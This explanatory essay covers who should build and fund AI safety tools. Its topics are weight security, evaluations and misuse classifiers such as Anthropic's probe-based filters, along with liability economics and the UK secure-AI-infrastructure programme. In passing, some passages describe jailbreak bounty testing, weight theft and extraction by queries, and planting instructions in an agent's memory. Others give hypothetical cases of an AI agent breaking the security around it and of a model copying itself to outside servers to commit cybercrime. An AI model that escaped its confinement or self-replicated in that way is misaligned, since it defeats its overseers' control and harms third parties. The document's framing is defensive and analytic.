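# Government funding of tools to protect AI models, detect risks and prevent misuse: who should build them and who should pay

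## The tools, the builders and the payers

AI safety tooling is the software, hardware and test methods that protect AI models from theft and tampering, detect dangers in them, or stop people from misusing them. Governments are spending more on it. For instance, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced new funds for the UK's model-testing institute and for defences against biological and cyber threats. Critics argue that the companies that build and sell the models should pay. They draw on the polluter pays principle, which holds that whoever creates a risk should pay to prevent it.

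The critics are addressing different questions. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) addresses who should pay for a tool, proposing that the leading AI companies pool money in a fund that hires independent testers. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was talking about legal liability for harm when he told an interviewer that the AI companies "need to take responsibility for themselves" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister who created the UK's testing institute, was talking about who should do the testing when he said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" (The Star, 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*).

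Who should build a tool and who should pay for it are separate questions, because the best builder may be a poor choice of payer. The developer is central to both. This is the company or other body that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that encode everything the model can do. The weights are stored in files, so anyone who copies the files has the model.

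### Three jobs

Protecting a model means keeping its weights from being stolen or altered. One tool is hardware that releases the weights only to an approved machine. The developer encrypts the stored weights, so a thief who takes the disk gets nothing usable. When a server has to run the model, a chip inside it takes a digital fingerprint of the machine's firmware and software and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the silicon. A separate key service checks the fingerprint against a list of approved configurations and sends the decryption key only if it matches one. The signed evidence is called attestation, and the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information on such methods, extends the term to cover the weights as well as the machine. Once the key arrives, the weights have to be readable somewhere in the server's memory. Confidential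 computing uses hardware to shield data and weights during use, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read them.

Detection means finding out what a model can do before somebody does harm with it, usually through a structured test called an evaluation. To learn whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers can build a practice computer network, give the model hacking software and a target inside the network, and record how far it gets. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a model, Mythos, but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. The developer or a government then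 has to act on an evaluation's results, because the test itself does not block misuse.

Misuse prevention works while people are using the model. The simplest example is a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The filter is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter that looks for harmful conversations instead of junk mail. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government research body that Sunak created, describes other safeguards in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*: developers can train the model to refuse, reserve more powerful or less restricted versions for vetted users, and repair weaknesses quickly after someone finds them.

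### One filter, from basic research to daily use

Anthropic has published enough about its filter against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requests to show where such a tool comes from. A key part of it began in a university. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, working at the University of Montreal, wanted to see what the successive layers of a neural network compute. Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, $h$. Alain and Bengio trained a very simple classifier on that list, leaving the network itself untouched:

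$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" describes a simple classifier, called a probe, that takes the list of numbers produced by one layer of a neural network. The probe multiplies the list by a table of weights $W$, adds constants $b$, and uses the softmax function to convert the result into a probability for each possible answer. The paper compares probes to thermometers. In tests on image-recognition networks, probes were better at identifying what was in the picture when they were attached to deeper layers. The experiments did not involve weapons or misuse. According to the acknowledgements, the work's Canadian public funders included the federal research council NSERC and Quebec's science fund.

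Anthropic paid for the prototype, which did not yet contain a probe. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules in ordinary language for which kinds of content the filter should allow and which it should block. A language model generated example conversations from these rules, and the researchers used the examples to train two classifiers, one to check the user's request and one to check the answer as it appeared. They invited 405 people to break the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every forbidden question. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But few customers would accept the prototype because, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025),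 it also refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing.

Turning the classifiers into a product therefore meant reducing the computing they needed and how often they refused harmless requests. An updated version refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request and answer together. The new classifier was harder to get past but needed 50% more computing than the two it replaced.

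The saving came largely from the probe, for which Cunningham and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio. A language model computes long lists of internal numbers anyway as it writes each token (a word or piece of a word), so a probe can reuse them at almost no cost. At token $t$ it calculates

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of internal numbers and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability, between 0 and 1, that the conversation is harmful. During training the researchers averaged the scores over a run of neighbouring tokens before this last step, because otherwise one odd word could condemn a whole conversation. In the finished system the probe screens all traffic. What it flags goes on to a slower and more expensive check, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, and a refusal follows only if that check also finds harm. This needs less than a fortieth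 of the computing of the single classifier that it replaced, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Testers attacked it for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Daily operation, the one stage with no end date, adds computing to every conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1%. The developer pays for it first, and how much customers end up paying depends on pricing, though Anthropic did write that the earlier version's 23.7% overhead had the effect of "making the models more expensive to use". The filter also turns away some harmless questions, a burden on users that appears in no budget.

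Canadian taxpayers supported the basic research, a developer paid for the prototype and the product, and customers may be paying the running costs. Each stage could have been funded differently. For example, a public grant could have covered the prototype, or a charity could have funded the $15,000 prizes.

The split was different for Anthropic's separate filter for nuclear weapons conversations. Anthropic supplied the engineering but relied on expertise that US taxpayers had funded, because a private company does not know which secrets to look out for. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level its staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, ran hundreds of artificial prompts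 through it and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in that test and raised no false alarms. In real traffic, it flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together cleared them. On 21 August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the launch.

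### Builders against payers

Four kinds of builder and four kinds of payer are common in this field. The table gives real cases for four of the sixteen possible combinations.

| Builder | Taxpayer pays | Developer pays | Customer pays | Philanthropy pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | AISI's tests of leading models before release | | | |
| University | The Montreal research on probes | | | |
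| Developer | | Anthropic's prototype filter | | |
| Independent firm or non-profit | | | | Outside testing of AI models |

The top left cell is the simplest arrangement. At the AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science ministry, civil servants test models built by private companies. The institute also funds other builders through grants to academics and non-profits. The bottom right cell describes the small organisations that test models from outside. Koivula and Tlaie write that philanthropy has helped to keep these organisations going but is too unpredictable and too small to support the field for long.

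The customer column is blank because the market is young. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston, whose venture fund backs start-ups that develop safety tools, argues that safety can go together with profit. Investors in such firms get their money back only if somebody eventually buys the product, and it is not obvious who will. In its call for information on securing AI infrastructure, the UK government asked industry who the likely customers for better security are.

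Many projects fall into several cells. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes a planned UK lab that will be an independent non-profit and use AI to spot biological threats early and speed up vaccines and treatments. Taxpayers provide cash, OpenAI and Anthropic provide model credits and other in-kind help, and the government also hopes for philanthropic money.

Choosing a row can itself be a policy decision. In the United States, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory tests before a model's release. The proposal assumes that a new industry of private assessors will run them. The institute points out that a government-run service could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers to assess. Taxes or charges to the developers could fund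 either option.

### Words for moving the bill

A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, usually for a stated purpose. The Asset's *Taxing AI to serve public good* gives the example of the American gasoline tax, which pays for highways, and names AI safety research among the things a similar tax on AI could support. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, has proposed an AI levy to fund culture rather than safety. Every commercial provider of AI models in Europe would pay a share of its revenue into a European fund, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*.

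A user fee is narrower than a levy because the firm pays for a public service that it receives itself, as a drug maker does when a regulator charges for reviewing a new medicine. A bill from AISI for testing a developer's latest model would be a user fee, whereas a compulsory contribution to AISI's research from every developer, whether or not it had a model to test, would be a levy. Either would fill the blank cell in the table where a developer pays a government laboratory. The fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose is neither, because they ask the companies to set it up themselves.

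The economic idea of a public good helps explain why people dispute who should pay for these tools. A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. The probe method fits this definition well. Anthropic's use of it does not limit anyone else's, and because Alain and Bengio published it, nobody has to pay them for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI safety as a whole. Individual tools, however, differ in how well they fit the definition. Anthropic can keep its trained filter to itself, and a maker of secure chips can refuse to ship to anyone who has not paid.

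An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If an Anthropic filter stops somebody from building a weapon, most of the people it saves are not Anthropic's customers and pay nothing for the benefit. Harm also falls on outsiders. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model law from a campaign group, warns that one failure of a leading AI model could do more damage than any victim or insurer could absorb. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) calls the resulting gap between what is profitable for a company and what is safe for the public "social misalignment".

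Open-weight models complicate all these arrangements. Anyone may download their weights, so the developer no longer controls their use. Protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose, and a filter on the developer's own servers does not affect copies that run elsewhere. The AI Security Institute considers monitoring, access limits and later repairs largely infeasible once the weights are public, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Evaluations before release still work. Beyond that, the institute looks to new research on preventing misuse of such models and to making society more resilient to it. A developer that gives its weights away may have no subscription or access fees to pay for either.

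## Why developers may spend too little on safety tools

Developers already pay for some safety tools that no law requires, as Anthropic did with its weapons filter. The economic case for government involvement is that a developer left to itself will stop spending while another dollar on safety would still save the public more than a dollar. Economists give three reasons. Part of the harm from an AI model falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has little reason to care how far the damage from a disaster exceeds that amount. Rivals can also use a developer's safety findings without paying for them. These problems need different solutions. For example, making developers compensate victims would address harm to outsiders but would not stop rivals from copying research.

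### Harm to outsiders

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou compared what an investment earns for the investor, its private net product, with what it earns for society, its social net product. A factory owner who spends money on reducing chimney smoke gets little of it back, because most of the benefit goes to the neighbours, who have less washing and cleaning to do and need less artificial light. A lamp at the door of a private house also lights the street. Owners who consider only their private returns will invest less in such things than would be best for society. Renegotiating contracts with customers and suppliers does not solve this, because the people who breathe the smoke have no contract with the factory.

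AI models can also harm people other than their developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which harm the people depicted psychologically and socially. According to the same report, companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace to its source. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A firm that deploys agents without checking them keeps the gains, while society bears the risk of a wider failure.

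Developers have more financial reason to prevent harm to customers than harm to third parties, because customers can take their money elsewhere. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, reviewed the economics of accidents in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and concluded that markets discipline firms better when the victims are customers. If an AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's systems, the client will pay less for the agent next time or drop it. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits cybercrimes, the victims aren't customers, so they can't respond this way. Customers, too, can only respond to safety problems they can see. Trout cites economic models in which firms take less care the harder it is for buyers to judge how safe a product is.

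### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

Even if the courts worked perfectly and every outsider could sue, a developer would still ignore the part of a very large harm that exceeds its assets. The legal economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on how careful that person is. The same is true of firms. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions.

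The newsletter article *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) gives a numerical example for AI. It starts from a scenario by the policy analyst Dean Ball, in which an attacker uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Baker assumes that a company of that size would fail once claims reached $400 billion, since much of its market value is goodwill, so larger claims would make no difference to it. If the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, its expected cost to society (the harm multiplied by the chance) is $500 million, but the company counts only $40 million.

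Those figures do not yet show how much anyone should spend, because safety spending has falling returns. Baker's results fit a curve on which each $20 million cuts the chance of disaster tenfold. The first $20 million removes $450 million of expected harm and the next $20 million removes only $45 million. With spending *x* in millions of dollars and a starting chance *p*₀ of 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster is

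$$p(x) = p_0 \times 10^{-x/20}$$

Shavell's model gives the rule for when to stop. A party that counts a loss of *L* (also in millions) chooses *x* to make the sum of its spending and its expected loss as small as possible:

$$x + p(x)\,L$$

The sum is smallest where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\ln 10}{20}\,p(x)\,L = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(x)\,L = \frac{20}{\ln 10} \approx 8.69$$

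Whatever loss a party counts, then, it stops when $8.69 million of expected loss remains. Solving for *x*:

$$x = 20\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{p_0 L}{8.69}\right)$$

The company, which starts with an expected loss of $40 million, would stop spending at about $13.3 million. Society, which starts with an expected loss of $500 million, would stop at about $35.2 million. When the company stops, the expected harm to society is still about $109 million, compared with $8.7 million if spending reached $35.2 million. Baker gives $122 million instead of $109 million, which is the $109 million plus the $13.3 million the company spent.

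The example's inputs are all invented: the size of the harm, its probability, the point at which the company fails and the effect of the spending. The effect of the spending matters a great deal. If a tenfold cut in risk cost $200 million instead of $20 million, the company would spend nothing, while the best amount for society would be about $152 million. The example is still useful for showing that the shortfall depends mainly on the cap on the company's losses. The table changes that cap and keeps Baker's other assumptions.

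| Most the company can lose | What it spends | Shortfall against $35.2 million | Expected harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $35.2 million | $500 million |
| $100 billion | $1.2 million | $34.0 million | $434 million |
| $400 billion | $13.3 million | $21.9 million | $109 million |
| $800 billion | $19.3 million | $15.9 million | $54 million |
| $2 trillion | $27.2 million | $8.0 million | $22 million |
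| $5 trillion | $35.2 million | None | $8.7 million |

A company with less than about $87 billion to lose spends nothing on safety, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar. Above that point, each doubling of the amount it can lose adds about $6 million of spending. Shavell proved that, in general, a firm that must pay for any harm it causes takes no care when its assets are very low, then takes more care as its assets rise.

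The cap also affects whether a company takes the risk at all. With a $400 billion cap, releasing the model has an expected cost to Baker's company of about $22 million ($13.3 million of spending and $8.7 million of expected loss). The company will release the model if it expects to earn more than that, even though the expected cost to everyone together is $122 million.

The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the legally required care pays nothing. Shavell showed that this stronger incentive can lead even a firm that could not cover the damage to take full care. In Baker's example, if courts required $35.2 million of precautions, a company with more than about $1.8 trillion to lose would comply, but a company with $400 billion to lose would still find it cheaper to be negligent and risk bankruptcy.

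There is good evidence from other industries that firms with limited assets take too little care, including studies of environmental hazards that Trout cites. But Trout also tested AI developers against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and concluded that capped losses were not the industry's main distortion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all absorb that liability, though many start-ups could not. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and xAI, would not behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

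That conclusion depends heavily on the $20 billion figure. A $5 trillion harm would exceed the 2025 market value of any of those four giants, so Trout can be right about large accidents and Ball about extreme ones. Company values also change quickly. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion in 2025, and Ball put it at $800 billion a year later. Under Baker's assumptions, that growth would raise the company's spending from nothing to $13.3 million. This isn't very reassuring, because a company that has grown so much probably has more capable models and more users, so the harm it could do may have grown too.

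When the harm is deaths, the dollar figure depends on the value assigned to a life. US regulators generally value one statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of one death is worth $100,000, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2026) on the economist Chad Jones. By that measure, Baker's $5 trillion is equivalent to 500,000 deaths.

### Findings that rivals use for free

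A developer could do too little safety research even if it had enough money to pay for any accident and the courts worked perfectly. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), traced the problem to the fact that research produces information, which is expensive to discover and cheap to copy. A firm that sells a finding to one buyer creates a competitor, because the buyer can pass it on. Buyers also cannot tell what a finding is worth until they know it, and then they have no need to pay for it.

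Patents let inventors collect only part of a discovery's value. Arrow imagined someone who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. To collect the full value, that person would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for this property, and every inventor who got the idea of testing similar metals. No patent system could track all these people. Employees also spread knowledge when they change jobs. Arrow added that research is risky and that firms can insure only partly against failure, because a fully insured researcher would have less reason to succeed. He expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful only for further research.

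The Montreal work on probes was research of this kind, and nobody could have predicted that it would be used in a weapons filter. Developers can also spend too little on more practical work. Suppose a new test for dangerous behaviour costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million. The test is worth $20 million to the industry, but any developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million.

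A developer could instead keep its findings secret and capture more of the benefit, but the knowledge would then do less good. In safety work that loss could be serious, because a test that only one company has leaves other companies' models untested. Competition can make underspending worse. Trout points out that much safety research is a fixed cost that a firm pays before it sells anything. With more rivals, each firm has fewer sales from which to recover that cost.

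Some economists do not accept that this justifies public money. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a US National Academies study of government support for computing research, lists serious theoretical objections to subsidising research. It still finds that the evidence supports the general presumption that markets alone invest too little in scientific and technical knowledge.

### Which tools developers have reason to buy

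These arguments apply much more to some safety tools than to others, depending on how much of a tool's benefit goes to the developer that pays for it.

| Tool | What the developer gets | What other people get | Developer's motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding its own model weights | Keeps its most valuable asset | Thieves cannot misuse the model | Strong |
| Filtering requests on its own service | Fewer scandals and lawsuits, but some annoyed customers | Fewer victims of misuse | Moderate |
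| Testing its own model before release | Early warning of faults that would cost it business | Early warning of danger | Moderate, and weak for dangers that customers never see |
| Publishing a new test method | Better tests of its own models | Every developer, regulator and researcher can use it | Weak |
| Basic research | A distant and uncertain result | Anyone can build on it | Very weak |

Of the safety tools, security for model weights is closest to an ordinary business expense. A developer whose weights are stolen may see a rival offer the same model without having paid to train it, so it has a strong reason to pay for good security. It has less reason to consider other harms from theft, such as a thief stripping out the safeguards and using the model for cyberattacks. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) argues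 more generally that private companies may rationally invest too little in computer security because attacks on one firm also hurt others.

The problem is milder here, as Baker's curve illustrates. On that curve, the shortfall depends only on the ratio of the total harm to the harm the developer counts, provided the developer spends anything at all. If half the damage from a theft would fall on the developer, it would underspend by about $6 million, compared with $21.9 million in the $5 trillion example, where it counts $1 of every $12.50 of harm.

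A developer that publishes a test method pays the whole cost of developing it, while its rivals get the method for free. The method may also reveal embarrassing problems with the developer's own model. Open-weight developers have an especially weak reason to pay for research into safeguards that survive retraining, because neither the people who would remove the safeguards nor the victims of the resulting misuse are their customers.

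However, the type of tool is only a rough guide to a developer's incentive to spend, because a single tool can involve several kinds of spending. A developer may have a strong incentive to install secure chips, which protect its own model weights, but a weak incentive to develop and publish a better way of checking such chips, which would protect every developer's weights.

### Pressures that push spending up

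Developers have customers to consider as well as the lawsuits discussed so far. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models mathematically how those customers behave. In it, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses; Tsoy's example is travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the damage is to the agency's reputation, not the supplier's.

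The supplier of an AI model decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each travel agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency can add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for travellers. Accidents cost the supplier nothing directly, but it still has a reason to prevent them, because a safer model saves the agencies money and they will pay a higher fee for it.

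In Tsoy's model, competition among the agencies raises their safety spending, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The agencies generally spend more than would maximise the industry's total profits, which counts against the claim that markets neglect safety, but they do not necessarily spend more than would be best for the public. The supplier may still spend too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value that its safety work creates. Minimum safety rules raise spending, though strict ones cut profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

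Tsoy deliberately left out catastrophes and modelled smaller, more frequent errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice. Customer pressure probably works best on errors like these. A travel agency notices when its chatbot insults people, but it has no way to see that the chance of a disaster has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and it has little reason to pay for the difference.

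Reputation and the fear of regulation give developers more reason to spend on safety, since a company that caused a catastrophe could expect public anger and new laws. But its competitors would suffer too. Trout compares the possible damage to that from Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant that hurt the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. Each developer therefore has an interest in the others' safety, but when it decides how much to spend, it has no reason to count the harm an accident would do to them. Good behaviour by one company protects all of them, which creates the same problem as the shared test method.

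The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers who delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Several leading developers have adopted safety measures voluntarily, but the report finds little evidence on how well these work in the long run. Trout considers the race for market share, research spillovers and founders' overconfidence at least as important as capped losses. Market pressure seems a good reason to expect decent spending on fixing everyday faults that annoy customers, but a much weaker reason to expect enough spending on preventing rare disasters or on shared research.

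### What a market failure leaves open

If developers spend too little, a government can in principle improve matters by getting them to spend more, but this does not mean that the government should pay. Pigou named two obvious ways to close the gap between private and social returns, "bounties and taxes", and different people pay for each. His examples include roads, which British motorists paid for through petrol duty and a licence tax, and police administration, which the authorities funded entirely.

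Baker's example of an imaginary company shows that the two questions are separate. Suppose a government wants the company to spend $35.2 million instead of $13.3 million. It could order the company to do so or offer it a grant. The extra $21.9 million would reduce the company's own expected loss by about $8 million, so a grant of about $14 million, on the condition that the company spends the full amount, would be enough to persuade it. The expected harm from the model would be $8.7 million under either the order or the grant.

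Who pays affects how many risky models companies release. With the grant, a release still costs the company only about $22 million. Under the order it costs about $36 million, which is closer to the $44 million it now costs society. Shavell noted that even direct safety regulation leaves this last gap, because a firm that follows the rules does not pay for the harm that remains. Liability and compulsory insurance could close more of the gap, but they have their own difficulties.

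Companies may spend less efficiently under government pressure than they would by choice. Baker models this by assuming that each dollar beyond the company's voluntary $13.3 million achieves only half as much. On the curve used above, the best total spending then rises to about $45 million, which leaves about $17 million of expected harm. That is worse than the ideal but much better than the $109 million of expected harm without intervention. If the spending a regulator required achieved nothing, it would only add to the cost.

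Arrow concluded that the government or another body that does not depend on profit would have to finance research. But he also saw a larger role for research institutes, which he thought industry, government or private philanthropy could fund. In the arithmetic example above, five developers that each put $2 million into a common fund would get their $10 million test method without public money, if somebody could get all five to pay.

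Richard Nelson made a similar case for publicly funded science three years before Arrow, but later became dissatisfied with the reasoning. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he objected that showing where markets work badly does not explain what universities or public laboratories do well. He thought one had to ask directly how the money would be raised and who would do the work on what terms. He preferred universities and public laboratories for basic research because they are more inclined than companies to publish everything they find. That argument concerns who should do the research, and it would hold equally well if the developers paid.

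## Public research on protecting AI models from theft and tampering

Developers have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights, so public spending on weight security needs more justification than spending on basic research. The main British example is a joint research programme run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's authority on defending computer systems. On 29 January 2026 the UK government published a call for information to ask companies and universities what the programme should study.

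The call describes attacks in which an intruder steals a model, reads the sensitive data it is processing, changes its behaviour or shuts it down. It also describes the risk that an AI agent deployed by the operator breaks the security around it. The government's stated aims are national security and economic growth. It wants companies to see Britain as a trusted place to develop and run the most advanced models. British taxpayers could therefore gain from the research even when the protected model belongs to an American firm.

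### The eight research areas

One area is network separation. A cross-domain solution connects two networks with different levels of trust and lets only certain information cross. In an AI data centre, the weights could sit on an inner network while customers connect to an outer one. A gateway between them would let questions in and answers out, and could reduce each answer to plain text, rebuild it in a fixed format and block anything too long. Such equipment exists for high-security systems, and the programme aims for a commodity version fast enough for AI workloads.

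Two more areas deal with what a machine is allowed to run. Under secure boot, each piece of start-up software checks the next before starting it, and attestation lets someone elsewhere confirm the result. The programme is interested in formal methods, which prove mathematically that code meets its specification. It also seeks a form of digital rights management, the technology that film companies use against copying. For AI, this would make weights harder to copy and confirm that a server is running exactly the approved weights.

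Confidential computing and cryptography cover the moment when the weights are in use. Confidential computing hardware can still leak through side channels, such as small differences in timing or power use that reveal something about the data inside. The programme wants hardware that resists this better. Some forms of cryptography would avoid the need for readable weights altogether, because they allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If $E(a)$ and $E(b)$ are the encrypted forms of two numbers, a server without the key can combine them into the encrypted form of their sum:

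$$E(a) \oplus E(b) = E(a+b)$$

A server could in principle run a whole model this way without being able to read its weights. But each simple operation becomes a much longer calculation, which is a serious problem for models that perform enormous numbers of them. One aim of the call is to find out which uses are practical.

Large models also pose an unusual monitoring problem because they are too big for one chip, so operators spread them over many chips joined by very fast links. An intruder who controls one part of the cluster could use those links to reach the others and collect the weights. The programme is looking for ways to detect this without slowing the links. It also covers records of activity across the whole system, which investigators need after a break-in.

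The last area is defence against extraction through queries. An attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, without having to break in. In its reply to the call, the Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body that promotes confidential computing, called this method simple but slow. Copying the weights from a server's memory, by contrast, gives the thief a perfect copy.

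Some of these goals conflict. Investigators want detailed records, but the consortium warns that secrets can leak through logs, debugging tools and telemetry (measurements that a system sends to its operators). Part of the research is therefore deciding what to record.

### One protected deployment, step by step

When a developer runs its model on rented cloud servers, ordinary cloud security keeps outsiders away but often leaves the weights readable to the cloud company's administrators and to the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among several customers. The consortium recommends treating the rented infrastructure as untrusted.

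A developer can encrypt a model's weights before uploading them and keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built to store keys. A thief who steals a disk or a backup then cannot read the weights. Encryption slows the server only slightly, because the server decrypts the weights when it loads them, not for every answer. Encryption does not protect against a thief who copied the weights before they were encrypted, for example from the training cluster.

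**Proving the machine's state.** The fingerprint used for attestation has to cover every piece of software that the rented server loads as it starts. A common design builds it up in a chain:

$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the fingerprint of the $i$-th piece of software, $r_{i-1}$ is the result so far, and $\|$ means joining the two. $H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a short number that changes unpredictably if the input changes at all. Altering one piece of software, or loading the pieces in a different order, therefore changes the final value. The server's security chip signs that value together with a random number that the developer has just sent. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing a report signed before the server was compromised.

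This check takes place mostly at start-up and hardly slows the model's answers. It does make maintenance harder, because every software update changes the final value, and somebody has to approve the new value first or healthy servers will fail the check. The check can confirm that a server is running the approved software, but not that the software is free of flaws that could let an intruder in.

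The decryption key goes only into a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, on a server whose report matches the developer's policy. A thief who copies the encrypted file to another machine cannot run it, and neither can a cloud administrator who has altered the server. The consortium proposes this method to meet the programme's need for a copy control.

The weak point is the list of approved software. An employee who can add to it could approve a program that writes the weights to a disk, and that program would pass every technical check. Requiring two people from different teams to agree to each change would reduce that risk but slow updates.

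While a model is in use, confidential computing protects its weights. Most of the computation happens on accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI arithmetic, so the accelerators and their connection to the main processor need the same protection as the processor itself. How much this slows the model down depends largely on how much data has to move. If encryption doubled transfer times, a job that spends 5% of its time on transfers would take 5% longer, and one that spends 40% would take 40% longer.

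Customers can benefit from this step too. Before sending a patient's details, a hospital's software could check the server's attestation and encrypt the details so that only the checked environment can read them. The consortium recommends encryption designed to resist quantum computers, because an attacker could record the traffic today and decrypt it years later.

Side channels, software flaws and attacks on the content a model handles remain dangers during use. For example, an attacker may plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory that cause harm weeks later. Confidential computing would protect that poisoned memory along with everything else, so the consortium also wants software that scans what goes into an agent's memory.

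**Watching what leaves.** Weights are very large and answers are very small, which gives the defender an advantage. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a model whose weights fill one terabyte (a trillion bytes) in about 13 minutes. If the service sends 1,000 answers per second of about 2,000 bytes each, it needs only two megabytes per second. If the gateway capped outgoing traffic at that rate, copying the weights would take nearly six days and leave no room for real answers. A thief who used only 1% of the traffic to avoid notice would need about 19 months, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

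The inspection adds a short delay to each answer, and the limit hinders legitimate large transfers, such as sending a new version of the model to another data centre. The limit does not protect the decryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long and would fit in a single answer, and a thief with the key and a copy of the encrypted file has the model. The limit also does not stop extraction through queries, because the answers are what the attacker wants. The consortium recommends limiting how fast each customer can ask questions and monitoring for suspicious patterns, but says that developers cannot fully prevent this kind of copying.

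### Who would buy the protection, and what the programme has spent

Developers and cloud companies can buy much of this equipment themselves, so the case for public money is stronger for parts that everyone would share. For example, the consortium wants researchers to standardise attestation reports so that they work across chips from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA.

In its call, the government asked who the likely customers are, how much risk they will accept, and what level of investment the threats justify. The consortium replied that it expects demand from organisations with valuable weights, and from public bodies, defence and healthcare, which hold very sensitive data. It also says that regulation increasingly drives purchases, citing the EU's AI Act and British data protection law. If so, a government could create customers by writing security rules, without paying for the products. The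 consortium did not suggest a level of investment.

HackerOne's *Response to UK Secure AI Infrastructure Call for Information* (2026) recommended testing AI models before and after release, because their weaknesses change as developers retrain them and connect them to other software. It also asked the government to promote legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith, which would cost taxpayers very little compared with a research programme. The response did not address the market questions, but the company's business is useful evidence on them. HackerOne connects organisations with independent security researchers who look for flaws, often for a reward. Its customers include Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, so some developers already pay outsiders to attack their systems.

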